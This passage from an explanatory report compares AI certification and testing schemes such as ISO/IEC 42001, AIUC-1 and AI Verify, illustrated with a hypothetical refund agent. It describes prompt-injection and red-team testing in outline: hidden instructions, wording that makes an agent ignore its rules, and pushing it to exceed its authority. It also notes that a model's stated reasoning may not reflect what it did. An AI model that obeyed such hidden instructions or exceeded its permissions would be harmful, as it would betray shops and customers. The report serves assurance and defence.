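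The HITRUST certification adds as many as 44 requirements, depending on the type of AI and the data. Tarnbrook's agent generates text and learned from confidential chats, so all 44 would apply. They include filtering and logging the model's inputs and outputs, limiting what it can access, and designing the system so that humans can intervene. Because Tarnbrook rents its model, it could rely partly or wholly on its supplier's HITRUST results for up to 25 of the requirements, if the supplier takes part in the scheme.

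To get the AI certificate, a company must also pass one of HITRUST's general security assessments (e1, i1 or r2). The certificate lasts one year with e1 or i1 and two years with r2. According to HITRUST (2024), the company must average at least 83 on the AI requirements with e1 or i1, or at least 62 with r2. Because this is an average, a company can score badly on one requirement and still pass.

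One requirement that does concern behaviour is that the company must carry out security tests, such as red-teaming, before it deploys a new model and at least once a year, and act on the results. The suggested procedure is for HITRUST's outside assessor to check a sample of the company's test reports to confirm that the tests took place on time and led to suitable measures. The assessor doesn't attack the agent. The requirement also sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. Tarnbrook could find that one hidden instruction in ten works, add a filter, and satisfy the assessor without showing that the success rate had fallen below some fixed level.

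### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on good security practice for cloud computing, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. The scheme uses a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, a questionnaire of 320 questions, and a new section on protecting models, including their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

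The levels of STAR for AI involve quite different amounts of checking. As Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains, a company reaches Level 1 by answering a questionnaire about itself and publishing the answers in a public registry. It can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if its answers pass an automated check. Neither step involves an outside auditor. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can build on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2.

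The requirements for Level 2 have changed since Microsoft and Zendesk became the first to reach it in November 2025. At launch, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by the automated service (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). An auditor had examined how the company managed AI, but the company itself answered the questions about specific AI controls, and software graded its answers. A buyer therefore can't assume from an early Level 2 listing that an auditor checked those answers.

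Where an auditor does check the controls, they check whether the company has put them into effect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* gives procedures for this. But the furniture shop could know that a control is in place and still not know how often the refund agent follows a hidden instruction. The shop should ask Tarnbrook for any red-teaming records, which would show which attacks someone tried on the agent and how many worked. Since June 2026, companies in the registry have also been able to display a certificate from AIUC-1, a separate scheme for AI agents that includes quarterly red-teaming (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

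## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a certifier has audited how an organisation manages its AI work and found that it meets the standard. Unlike SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard requires Tarnbrook to consider how its refund agent could affect customers who write clumsy English, record its findings and decide what to do. But it sets no limit on how many of those customers the agent may wrongly refuse a refund.

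ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, and India has adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the furniture shop that bought the refund agent could seek a certificate too.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements that every certified organisation must meet are in clauses 4 to 10.

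- *Clause 4, context.* The organisation determines what its AI systems are for, whether it develops, provides or uses them, whose expectations matter, and which activities the management system covers.
- *Clause 5, leadership.* Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for the system.
- *Clause 6, planning.* The organisation assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls and sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable".
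- *Clause 7, support.* It provides money and competent people, and keeps its documents under control.
- *Clause 8, operation.* It carries out the plans, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.
- *Clause 9, performance evaluation.* It decides what to measure, audits itself, and has top management review the results.
- *Clause 10, improvement.* When something goes wrong, it corrects the fault, looks for the cause and for similar faults, and checks that the remedy worked.

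The organisation makes most of its judgements about AI under clause 6. It first sets criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. For each risk, it then estimates how bad the consequences would be and, where it can, how likely they are, and compares the result with its criteria. It chooses measures to reduce the risk, and designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

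The risk assessment includes harm to the organisation itself, whereas the impact assessment covers only effects on other people, whether individuals, groups or societies. The impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the refund agent, Tarnbrook would have to consider both honest customers whom the agent refuses and a shop that uses the agent's refusals to draw up a list of troublesome customers. Tarnbrook must document the results and take them into account in the risk assessment, but does not have to publish them.

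Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes the impact assessment as required for systems with a high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 has no such threshold, although an organisation can reasonably spend less effort on a spelling checker than on a refund agent. Dhiman also points to ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard that sets out the impact assessment in more detail. Clause 6.1.4 does not refer to it, so an organisation can use another method and still pass.

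### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard groups 38 controls under nine headings. Summaries usually list nine objectives, one for each heading, but the life cycle heading has two.

| Heading in Annex A | Controls | Example of what a control requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
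| Resources | 5 | Document the data that the system uses |
| Impacts | 4 | Assess possible effects on individuals and groups |
| Life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report harm from the system |
| Use | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended |
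| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among everyone involved |

An organisation does not need all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks require, checks them against the annex for omissions, and adds its own where the annex doesn't cover a risk. It then lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and justifies what it has included and left out. The furniture shop could leave out the control on documenting AI design because it designs no AI. Tarnbrook would struggle to justify leaving out the one on suppliers, since it rents its model.

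Two organisations can therefore hold the same certificate with different sets of controls. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so a customer can ask for the right document. The organisation has some discretion over whether to share that document, because the standard requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

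Annex B gives guidance on each control. For the process of reporting concerns, it recommends anonymous or confidential reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate, and protection from reprisals. An organisation has to consider this guidance but does not have to document its reasons for departing from it. Tarnbrook might set up an email address for concerns that goes directly to the head of product. An auditor could question whether anyone would dare to use it, but would struggle to show that it breached the control.

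### How one control passes

Control A.6.2.4 comes closest to requiring that an AI system works. Under it, the organisation must define and document measures for checking that the system meets its specification (verification) and suits its purpose (validation), and specify criteria for using those measures.

Tarnbrook might require staff to put 400 old customer questions to the refund agent before each release and have two employees mark the answers against the shop's policy. If at least 90% are correct, the head of product may sign the release. The auditor reads the procedure, picks three of the past year's eleven releases, and asks for the test results and signatures. She also asks an engineer to explain how he chose the 400 questions. The records for the March release show 368 correct answers, or 92%, and the head of product's signature, which is good evidence that Tarnbrook follows the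 control.

A score of 92% also means that the agent got 32 questions wrong. At that error rate, a shop with 20,000 conversations a month would give about 1,600 customers a wrong answer. The auditor has no grounds to object to this rate in itself, because the standard sets no minimum score for accuracy, fairness or safety.

She does have grounds to object to the June release. It scored 348 out of 400, or 87%, which was below Tarnbrook's own pass mark, and Tarnbrook deployed it anyway. Control A.6.2.5 requires Tarnbrook to ensure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. If Tarnbrook had set the pass mark at 85%, the same agent would have passed with the same 52 wrong answers.

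However, an organisation cannot pick any number it likes. If Tarnbrook's impact assessment lists wrongful refusals as a serious harm but its test contains no messages in clumsy English, an attentive auditor can ask how the test addresses that harm. The AI policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, so a legal limit would override a laxer internal one. Where there is no such limit, the auditor mostly checks whether Tarnbrook follows its own documents. Dhiman similarly says that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

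### From Stage 1 to the certificate

The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, lists both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist it uses to examine certifiers that want to offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

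The certifier must ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks of the AI system. If Tarnbrook asked for a certificate that left out the people who write the agent's instructions, the certifier should refuse.

In Stage 1, the auditors study documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability to learn how Tarnbrook has designed its management system and whether it is ready for the main audit. They report their findings in writing and warn Tarnbrook about anything that could count as a failure in the main audit, so that it has time to fix the problems.

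In Stage 2, the auditors check whether Tarnbrook follows its own policies, objectives and procedures in practice. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. They look at samples, and at the closing meeting they must tell the client that this introduces some uncertainty. The written report must carry a similar disclaimer.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The auditors must tie each one to a specific requirement and describe the evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the solution. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. If Tarnbrook had launched the refund agent without any impact assessment, that would probably be major, while one engineer's missing training record would be minor. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has dealt with every major nonconformity.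 If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of Stage 2, it has to repeat Stage 2. For minor nonconformities, it only needs to accept the client's plan for fixing them, so a company can receive its certificate with known faults not yet fixed. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

The certificate then runs on the usual three-year cycle, and the first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certifier's decision. Every surveillance audit covers complaints, changes, internal audits and what the client has done about earlier nonconformities.

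An AI product can change a lot in a year. If Tarnbrook's supplier replaced the underlying model a month after the decision, the auditors might not see how Tarnbrook had handled the change for another eleven months. Clients must tell their certifier without delay about matters that could affect the management system. The examples in the rules include a new owner, a new site and a major change to the management system's processes, but not a new model. Between audits, the standard makes Tarnbrook responsible for reassessing the risks itself.

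### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that certifiers were auditing against. Certifiers that issued certificates before then had only the general rules and whatever their accreditation bodies added.

The new rules concern independence and competence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if these are called "inspections". It may not outsource, although it may hire individual auditors from outside.

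Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. The auditor must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in three full audits, in the past five years. One year of AI-related experience is not much for judging the risk assessment of a company that trains its own models. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to know the client's technology and line of business. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

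Audit team leaders normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had this in 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits count instead. Some people now leading AI audits may therefore have gained their audit experience in information security.

Before the audit, certifiers must ask whether the client wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. But because the audit examines how the company manages its AI, the certifier may decide it does not need the material, and the client could then receive a certificate without anyone outside the company having seen its code.

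The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Tarnbrook may write on its website that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the refund agent. A separate product certification scheme can use the certificate as part of its evidence to avoid auditing the same thing twice, but it still needs its own requirements for the product.

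### Conformity and the safety of a deployed system

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) is a method for getting more information from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit when the AI controls a machine. Surve and two colleagues at Ben-Gurion University split clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor records whether the organisation conforms, as in an ordinary audit. The assessor also records which part of the machine or the organisation the evidence concerns, and scores how well established the practice is. Software applies fixed rules to these entries to set a target and recommend an action.

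The researchers tried this on Meridian Robotics, a company they invented. They wrote its policies and records and planted weaknesses in them. For example, Meridian has a good emergency stop but does not monitor how well its AI models perform in service. The scope of its management system also leaves out the network that carries stop commands to its robots.

Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%). Only 49 of those 143 answers (34.3%) reached what the researchers call high assurance, which required a practice to average at least 2.5 out of 4 for monitoring, improvement and coordination between the parts of the system. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

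The exercise shows that two practices can both conform while one is much better established, and that a list of audit findings alone does not show this difference. The numbers are not evidence that a third, or any other share, of a real company's conforming practices are strong. The researchers chose both the evidence and the threshold, and a gap was likely from the start because the second test is stricter than the first. Meridian also does not represent a typical certified company, because it had seven major nonconformities and a certifier would have had to refuse certification until it fixed them.

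Even the stronger score would not mean that a robot is safe. The method uses audit evidence and leaves out attacks on the software, tests of the controller and data from the machine in operation. The researchers present it as a way to decide where such tests are most needed.

They also applied it to a real accident in San Francisco in October 2023, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators later also criticised how Cruise had reported the accident.

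Two of the findings show what the method adds. The assessor recorded a major nonconformity under clause 7.4, on communication, for how Cruise disclosed what had happened, and another under clause 8.1, on operational control, for what the car did after the collision. An ordinary list would give the two equal weight, but *CEDAR-42001* assigns the first to the company's governance and the second to the car's decision-making. The remedy for the first is then better rules on disclosure, and the remedies for the second are tests of the control software and a safe way for the car to stay still.

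This was a retrospective study, and its results are weak evidence about whether an audit would have helped. The researchers could assess only 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and they scored 50 of those as nonconformities. That is to be expected, because accident reports describe what failed and seldom mention routine work that went well. The researchers also used the same reports both to score Cruise and to interpret the scores, so the study could not test whether the method identifies causes correctly. Cruise could not have held a certificate anyway, since the standard came out two months after the accident. A better test would be to give several assessors a company's internal records from before an accident, without telling them what happened, and see whether they identified the part that failed.

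### Who holds a certificate

ISO's annual survey is the usual source for the number of ISO certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists the survey's counts for 16 standards, from 1,474,118 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 to 26 for a standard used in the oil and gas industry. ISO/IEC 27001 has 96,709. ISO/IEC 42001 is not listed, so these figures do not show how widely companies have adopted it.

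Well-known holders include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, according to an article from the second half of 2026 by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). CEPA adds that the certificates held by Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, was certified in December 2025, according to its general counsel, Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*. Salesforce's certificate, which the company loosely calls an "accreditation", covers the AI agent platform Agentforce, the Einstein platform and the AI in Slack.

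Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier AI developers to get one. Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, issued it. ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months after the announcement, so Schellman could not have used the published version of those rules for the first audit. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would run until about January 2028.

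The announcement refers to "our AI management system" and does not list products. Anthropic includes ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and directs users of Claude Free, Pro and Max to another page. This suggests that the certificate covers the commercial products but leaves unclear whether it also covers the consumer ones. Customers can check the scope statement on the certificate, which Anthropic keeps in its online Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification under the date 21 October 2025 but gives no scope. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for a company and check whether its certificate number is valid.

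Anthropic's announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of its framework. An auditor checks the procedures for this testing, not Claude's behaviour.

### The case for the standard

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it makes somebody responsible. Without a management system, Tarnbrook might learn from a customer that its agent had invented a one-year return policy, and an engineer might correct only that answer. Under clause 10, someone has to find out why it happened, look for other invented policies and check later that the correction worked. Tarnbrook has to keep a record of this work, which an auditor may ask to see. Top management also has to review the trend in such failures, so it can't easily claim later that it didn't know about them.

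Companies that use the standard seem to value this. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI videos, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, also praises the standard for giving organisations a formal way to deal with risk. Adams works for the British Standards Institution, which sells certification, and a company that has paid for a certificate also has reason to praise it. Still, the benefit is plausible, particularly for a firm that previously had no inventory of its AI systems. A large developer with its own safety staff may gain less, because it probably does much of this already.

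It is harder to establish whether certified organisations have fewer AI incidents. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, promises that certification will lead to "fewer operational incidents" but gives no figures. *CEDAR-42001* did not test whether following its recommendations prevents accidents.

A convincing study would need a comparison group of similar organisations without a certificate, and HITRUST's breach figure also lacks such a group. Incident counts would be hard to interpret, because one of the controls requires an organisation to give people a way to report harm. Tarnbrook could well record more incidents in the year after certification than in the year before, even if its agent had improved.

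## Which schemes test the AI system itself?

Several schemes run an AI system and record what it does, but few issue a certificate. One that does is AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. To get an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent, Tarnbrook would have to let outsiders test the agent by attacking it, and repeat the test at least every three months.

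### What AIUC-1 requires

Published counts of AIUC-1's contents vary, partly because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company, counts 51 requirements in its guide *What is AIUC-1*. That matches the release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC reproduced in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 53 numbered headings, but AIUC had retired two of them earlier in the year and merged their contents into others. Each requirement has one or more controls under it.

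| Domain | Requirements | Example | Requirements for outside tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does | None |
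| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks | None |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of the agent's behaviour. The others mostly concern safeguards, policies and records, much like the requirements in the schemes that audit an organisation.

AIUC labels each control "should" or "may". Unlike ISO, AIUC seems to use "should" for the controls a company needs for certification, and it describes several "may" controls as supplemental. Under the requirement on unsafe use of tools, for example, Tarnbrook should cap the agent's transactions and log every tool use. It may also have a person approve sensitive actions, but it can get the certificate without this.

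Five requirements are also entirely optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality management system, and documenting the system for outsiders. Three of these would help Tarnbrook notice a problem between tests, so a customer has good reason to ask which ones it chose.

ElevenLabs says the controls also depend on what the agent can do. Tarnbrook's agent does not write code, so the secure-code requirement presumably would not apply to it.

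### Who audits and who tests

A company that wants the certificate first has AIUC look for gaps between its practices and the standard. According to an article by Schellman for the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC then helps the company close the gaps, for instance by updating policies or changing the software, and runs the technical tests. After the audit, AIUC reviews the material from the audit and the tests and issues the certificate.

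ISO/IEC 42006 forbids combining advice and certification in this way for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, instead of leaving that to an outside body such as ANAB.

Schellman was the first AIUC-1 auditor. The British Standards Institution (BSI) also carries out the audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited assessor.

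According to Sensiba, which sells these audits, the auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. If its description is accurate, this is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors may never see the code. An auditor who reads the configuration of Tarnbrook's payment system can see whether the £200 limit applies to every refund or only to those the agent labels as refunds.

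Logs can also help an investigator find out why the agent refunded £180 against the shop's policy. Many AI models produce a written account of their reasoning, but AIUC's *Response to Consultation* warns that this account may not reflect the steps the model actually took. It advises financial institutions to rely instead on records of what the agent read, which tools it used, what permissions it had and what happened as a result.

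### What the testers try

The six requirements for outside testing cover different kinds of failure.

- *Adversarial robustness.* The testers hide instructions in messages, look for wording that gets the agent to ignore its rules, and simulate malicious use of its tools.
- *Harmful outputs.* They look for angry replies, offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice.
- *Out-of-scope outputs.* They check whether the agent strays from its job, for instance by giving medical advice to someone who wants to return a mattress.
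- *Customer-defined risk.* They test for further dangers that the company has listed in its own risk taxonomy, a document that sorts possible harms by type and severity.
- *Hallucinations.* They look for confident statements that are false.
- *Tool calls.* They check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reads restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its own example. The company shows that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that a log records each use of a tool. The testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Their report records the criteria for an acceptable result, the faults they found, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. AIUC wrote the example for banks, and it leaves the bank that uses the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

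These tests would catch more of the refund agent's six possible failures than a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit would. Testers would send the agent hidden instructions, try to extract other customers' details and check its answers for invented policies. The £180 refund would be harder to catch because it is below the limit. Testers would notice it only if they knew the shop's returns policy and treated a breach of it as an unauthorised action.

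They could easily miss the agent's unfair treatment of people who write clumsy English. AIUC-1 includes bias among the harmful outputs and suggests the benchmark ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. An agent can avoid saying anything hateful and still refuse refunds more often to people who write poor English. If Tarnbrook listed this risk in its taxonomy, the testers would have to look for it under customer-defined risk, but Tarnbrook would have to think of the problem first, as it does with SOC 2.

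Certified companies and their auditors report different amounts of testing. Schellman says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of its own product. *AIUC-1*, on the anonymous site ai-era.pages.dev, quotes an announcement in which the software company UiPath reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios. These figures need not conflict, because one scenario may contain several prompts and an agent with more tools needs more tests. But they are of little use for comparing products, because none shows how often an agent failed.

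### What counts as a pass

The July 2026 requirements set no numerical pass mark. The requirement on hallucinations, for example, calls for qualified outside testers, tests at least every quarter, and records of the results and repairs, but it does not limit the share of answers that may be false. The requirement on adversarial robustness adds that each fault should have an owner and a deadline based on its severity. It also sets no limit on the share of attacks that may succeed.

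Suppose the testers ask Tarnbrook's agent 1,000 questions about the shop's policies, and it invents answers to 30 of them. Tarnbrook makes the agent look up the policy before it replies, and in the retest it invents eight answers. Tarnbrook has tested, recorded, repaired and retested, but whether eight is few enough depends on the criteria in the test report and on AIUC's judgement in deciding whether to issue the certificate.

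A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that mistakes matter less in an agent that suggests cushion colours than in one that pays out money, so a single limit would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. But AIUC could publish a limit for each type of agent. Without one, a buyer cannot assume that two certified refund agents make mistakes at similar rates.

AIUC-1 does not require companies to publish their failure rates either. It requires them to restrict access to test records and to limit public disclosure of technical details, including performance metrics. Withholding the wording of a successful attack makes sense, since others could copy it. A failure rate would help an attacker much less, and a buyer could ask to see it under a confidentiality agreement.

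### What a company can meet with documents

Many of the accountability requirements concern documents, such as a plan for responding when the agent gives harmful answers or a list of the places where the company processes data. An auditor can check that the plan names someone in charge, but testing the agent would add nothing to that check.

Documentation alone can also satisfy some controls in the Safety and Society domains, so Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind both domains. The Society domain has two requirements, one on preventing misuse for cyberattacks and one on preventing misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. For each, the only "should" control is to have test results from the developer of the underlying model. Tarnbrook could therefore meet both requirements by filing its supplier's reports.

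This is sensible for a refund agent. Tarnbrook has no specialists who could test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, while the model's developer probably has them. But the developer tested the model without Tarnbrook's instructions and tools. AIUC's own *Response to Consultation* argues that an assessment of the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls.

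A requirement's title also sometimes suggests more protection than its controls provide. "Protect IP & trade secrets" calls for safeguards that prevent AI systems from leaking confidential information, but its only "should" control is to give users guidance, for example by telling employees not to type trade secrets into the system. Software that detects confidential information in the agent's answers is a "may" control. A buyer who cares about leaks therefore needs to find out what Tarnbrook installed.

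### Twelve months, with tests every three

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and covers a specific system or product, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent. Fin says getting one takes four to ten weeks.

The frequent tests are probably the scheme's greatest strength. If Tarnbrook's supplier replaces the underlying model the day after a test, outsiders will test the agent again within about three months, whereas a year can pass between ISO/IEC 42001 audits. In the meantime, AIUC-1 requires Tarnbrook to have a named person approve the change and to run its own tests on the new version.

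However, Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results separately. The July requirements do not specify how bad those results must be before a company loses its certificate. Certificates issued in January and November may be based on different requirements, so a buyer should also check which quarterly release the audit used.

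The company applying for a certificate decides which agent to submit, and which tools and data it includes. Zeltser says the company has this freedom partly because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". AIUC suggested a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026: roughly, software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. But a definition would not settle what the certificate covers. If the furniture shop connects Tarnbrook's certified agent to its delivery system, the agent can now cancel deliveries, and nobody has tested whether a hidden instruction could make it do so.

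AIUC accepts this limit. It proposed telling banks that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of AI has the right configuration and controls. The shop would need to test the agent in its own setup, perhaps with Tarnbrook's help.

### Certified products and the link with SOC 2

Certified companies include ElevenLabs, UiPath and Fin, whose agent does much the same job as Tarnbrook's. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its Field Agents, which help accountants with audits and advisory work, had been certified after an audit by Schellman. KPMG followed in August with aIQ Capture, a platform that gathers knowledge about an organisation. On 18 November, BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026).

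Most of these announcements present the certificate as the first for a voice company, a Big Four accounting firm, or a platform in its category. This suggests that certificates were still uncommon in 2026 and that being early had some marketing value.

In October 2026 the AICPA, which writes the criteria for SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on an assurance offering for AI. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

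The two complement each other because SOC 2 examines security controls, and AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent and checks of its answers. A customer should check that both documents cover the same product. Tarnbrook's SOC 2 report might cover the whole company while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one version of one agent.

"Comprehensive" is too strong, because both halves could miss the biased refusals. A company could also put together such a package before October. Fieldguide already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it received its AIUC-1 certificate, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*.

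### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched AI Verify in 2022 for companies to test their own AI systems, and in 2023 made the software free for anyone to use and modify. The original version covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight. The software runs tests on the model for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the rest, the company answers questions about its processes and points to documents as evidence.

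Tarnbrook could run the software on its tool for ranking job applications. For the fairness test, Tarnbrook supplies past applications with known outcomes and chooses the groups to compare and a measure, such as how often the tool rejects qualified people. The test might show that the tool rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men. For the robustness test, the software makes small changes to the inputs and measures how much the model's performance drops.

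AI Verify then produces a report, which Tarnbrook can show to customers or keep to itself. AI Verify sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so Tarnbrook or its customer has to decide whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable. A customer also has to trust that Tarnbrook chose its test data fairly, unless an outside tester repeats the work. But anyone can inspect the test software, and the report, unlike an AIUC-1 certificate, contains error rates.

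The original tests suited models that sort or score things, and were of little use for a chatbot. In February 2025 the authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the software, began a pilot for products built on generative AI. They matched 17 organisations that used such products with 16 specialist testing firms, and published the lessons that May. Testers often had to create their own test data because existing benchmarks did not match the product's purpose. They found it useful to test the steps inside a product as well as its final answer. For Tarnbrook's agent, that would mean checking separately whether it found the right order, found the right policy and applied that policy correctly.

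The pilot issued no certificates. It shows that a common pass mark is hard to set, because a hospital's record-summarising tool and a bank's chatbot can fail in such different ways that their testers use few of the same measurements.

### A German catalogue and a public benchmark

The Fraunhofer catalogue, which researchers used to assess facial emotion recognition software, falls between a test and an audit. The version that Fraunhofer's institute for intelligent analysis published in 2021 covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. The developer first works out how much harm a failure in each area could do, then sets measurable targets and documents how its data, model, surrounding software and plans for operation meet them. The evidence includes test results.

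The assessor must judge whether the targets suit the risks and whether the evidence shows that the system meets those targets. If Tarnbrook set a target of 90% correct refunds, the assessor could object that the remaining 10% would cost customers too much. This assessment goes further than most audits of a management system. It also depends heavily on the assessor, since the catalogue sets no general pass marks. Completing the assessment does not produce a certificate, though a certifier could base one on the catalogue.

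MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes AI benchmarks, sets numerical limits in its AILuminate benchmark. The benchmark, released in December 2024, tests how general-purpose chat models respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It uses other AI models to check whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, and publishes a grade for each system tested.

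The grades mostly compare a system with a reference based on freely available models. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, a system graded "good" does so in 1% to 3% of its responses, and one graded "very good" does so at less than half the reference rate (below 1%). "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, whatever the reference's rate. A buyer can easily see which of two models did better.

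But the 2024 benchmark uses single prompts and gives the models no tools, so the furniture shop could learn nothing about refunds from a good grade. MLCommons could set common limits because it gave every model the same questions. AIUC's testers adapt their tests to each agent, which makes the results more relevant to that agent but harder to compare with another agent's.

### How the schemes compare

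The entries for AIUC-1 refer to its July 2026 release, and the others to the versions described above.

| Scheme | Object tested | Method and tester | Frequency | Pass mark | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent with its tools and safeguards | Attacks and other tests by AIUC; audit by an accredited firm | Tests at least every three months; audit every year | No numerical one in the requirements | Certificate, with no duty to publish failure rates |
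| AI Verify | A model that sorts or scores, and the processes around it | Open software and a questionnaire, usually completed by the company | Whenever the company chooses | None | A report with error rates, if the company releases it |
| Singapore's 2025 pilot | Products built on generative AI | Tests designed for each product by specialist firms | Once | None in common | Lessons and case studies, but no certificate |
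| Fraunhofer catalogue | An AI system and its documentation | An assessor's review of targets, test results and other evidence | No fixed interval | Targets set by the developer, which the assessor can reject | None required, and no certificate |
| AILuminate | A general-purpose chat model | Secret prompts from MLCommons, with AI models as judges | Once for each version tested | Five grades with numerical limits | A public grade, but no certificate |

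## Can a certificate show that an AI system is fair or ethical?

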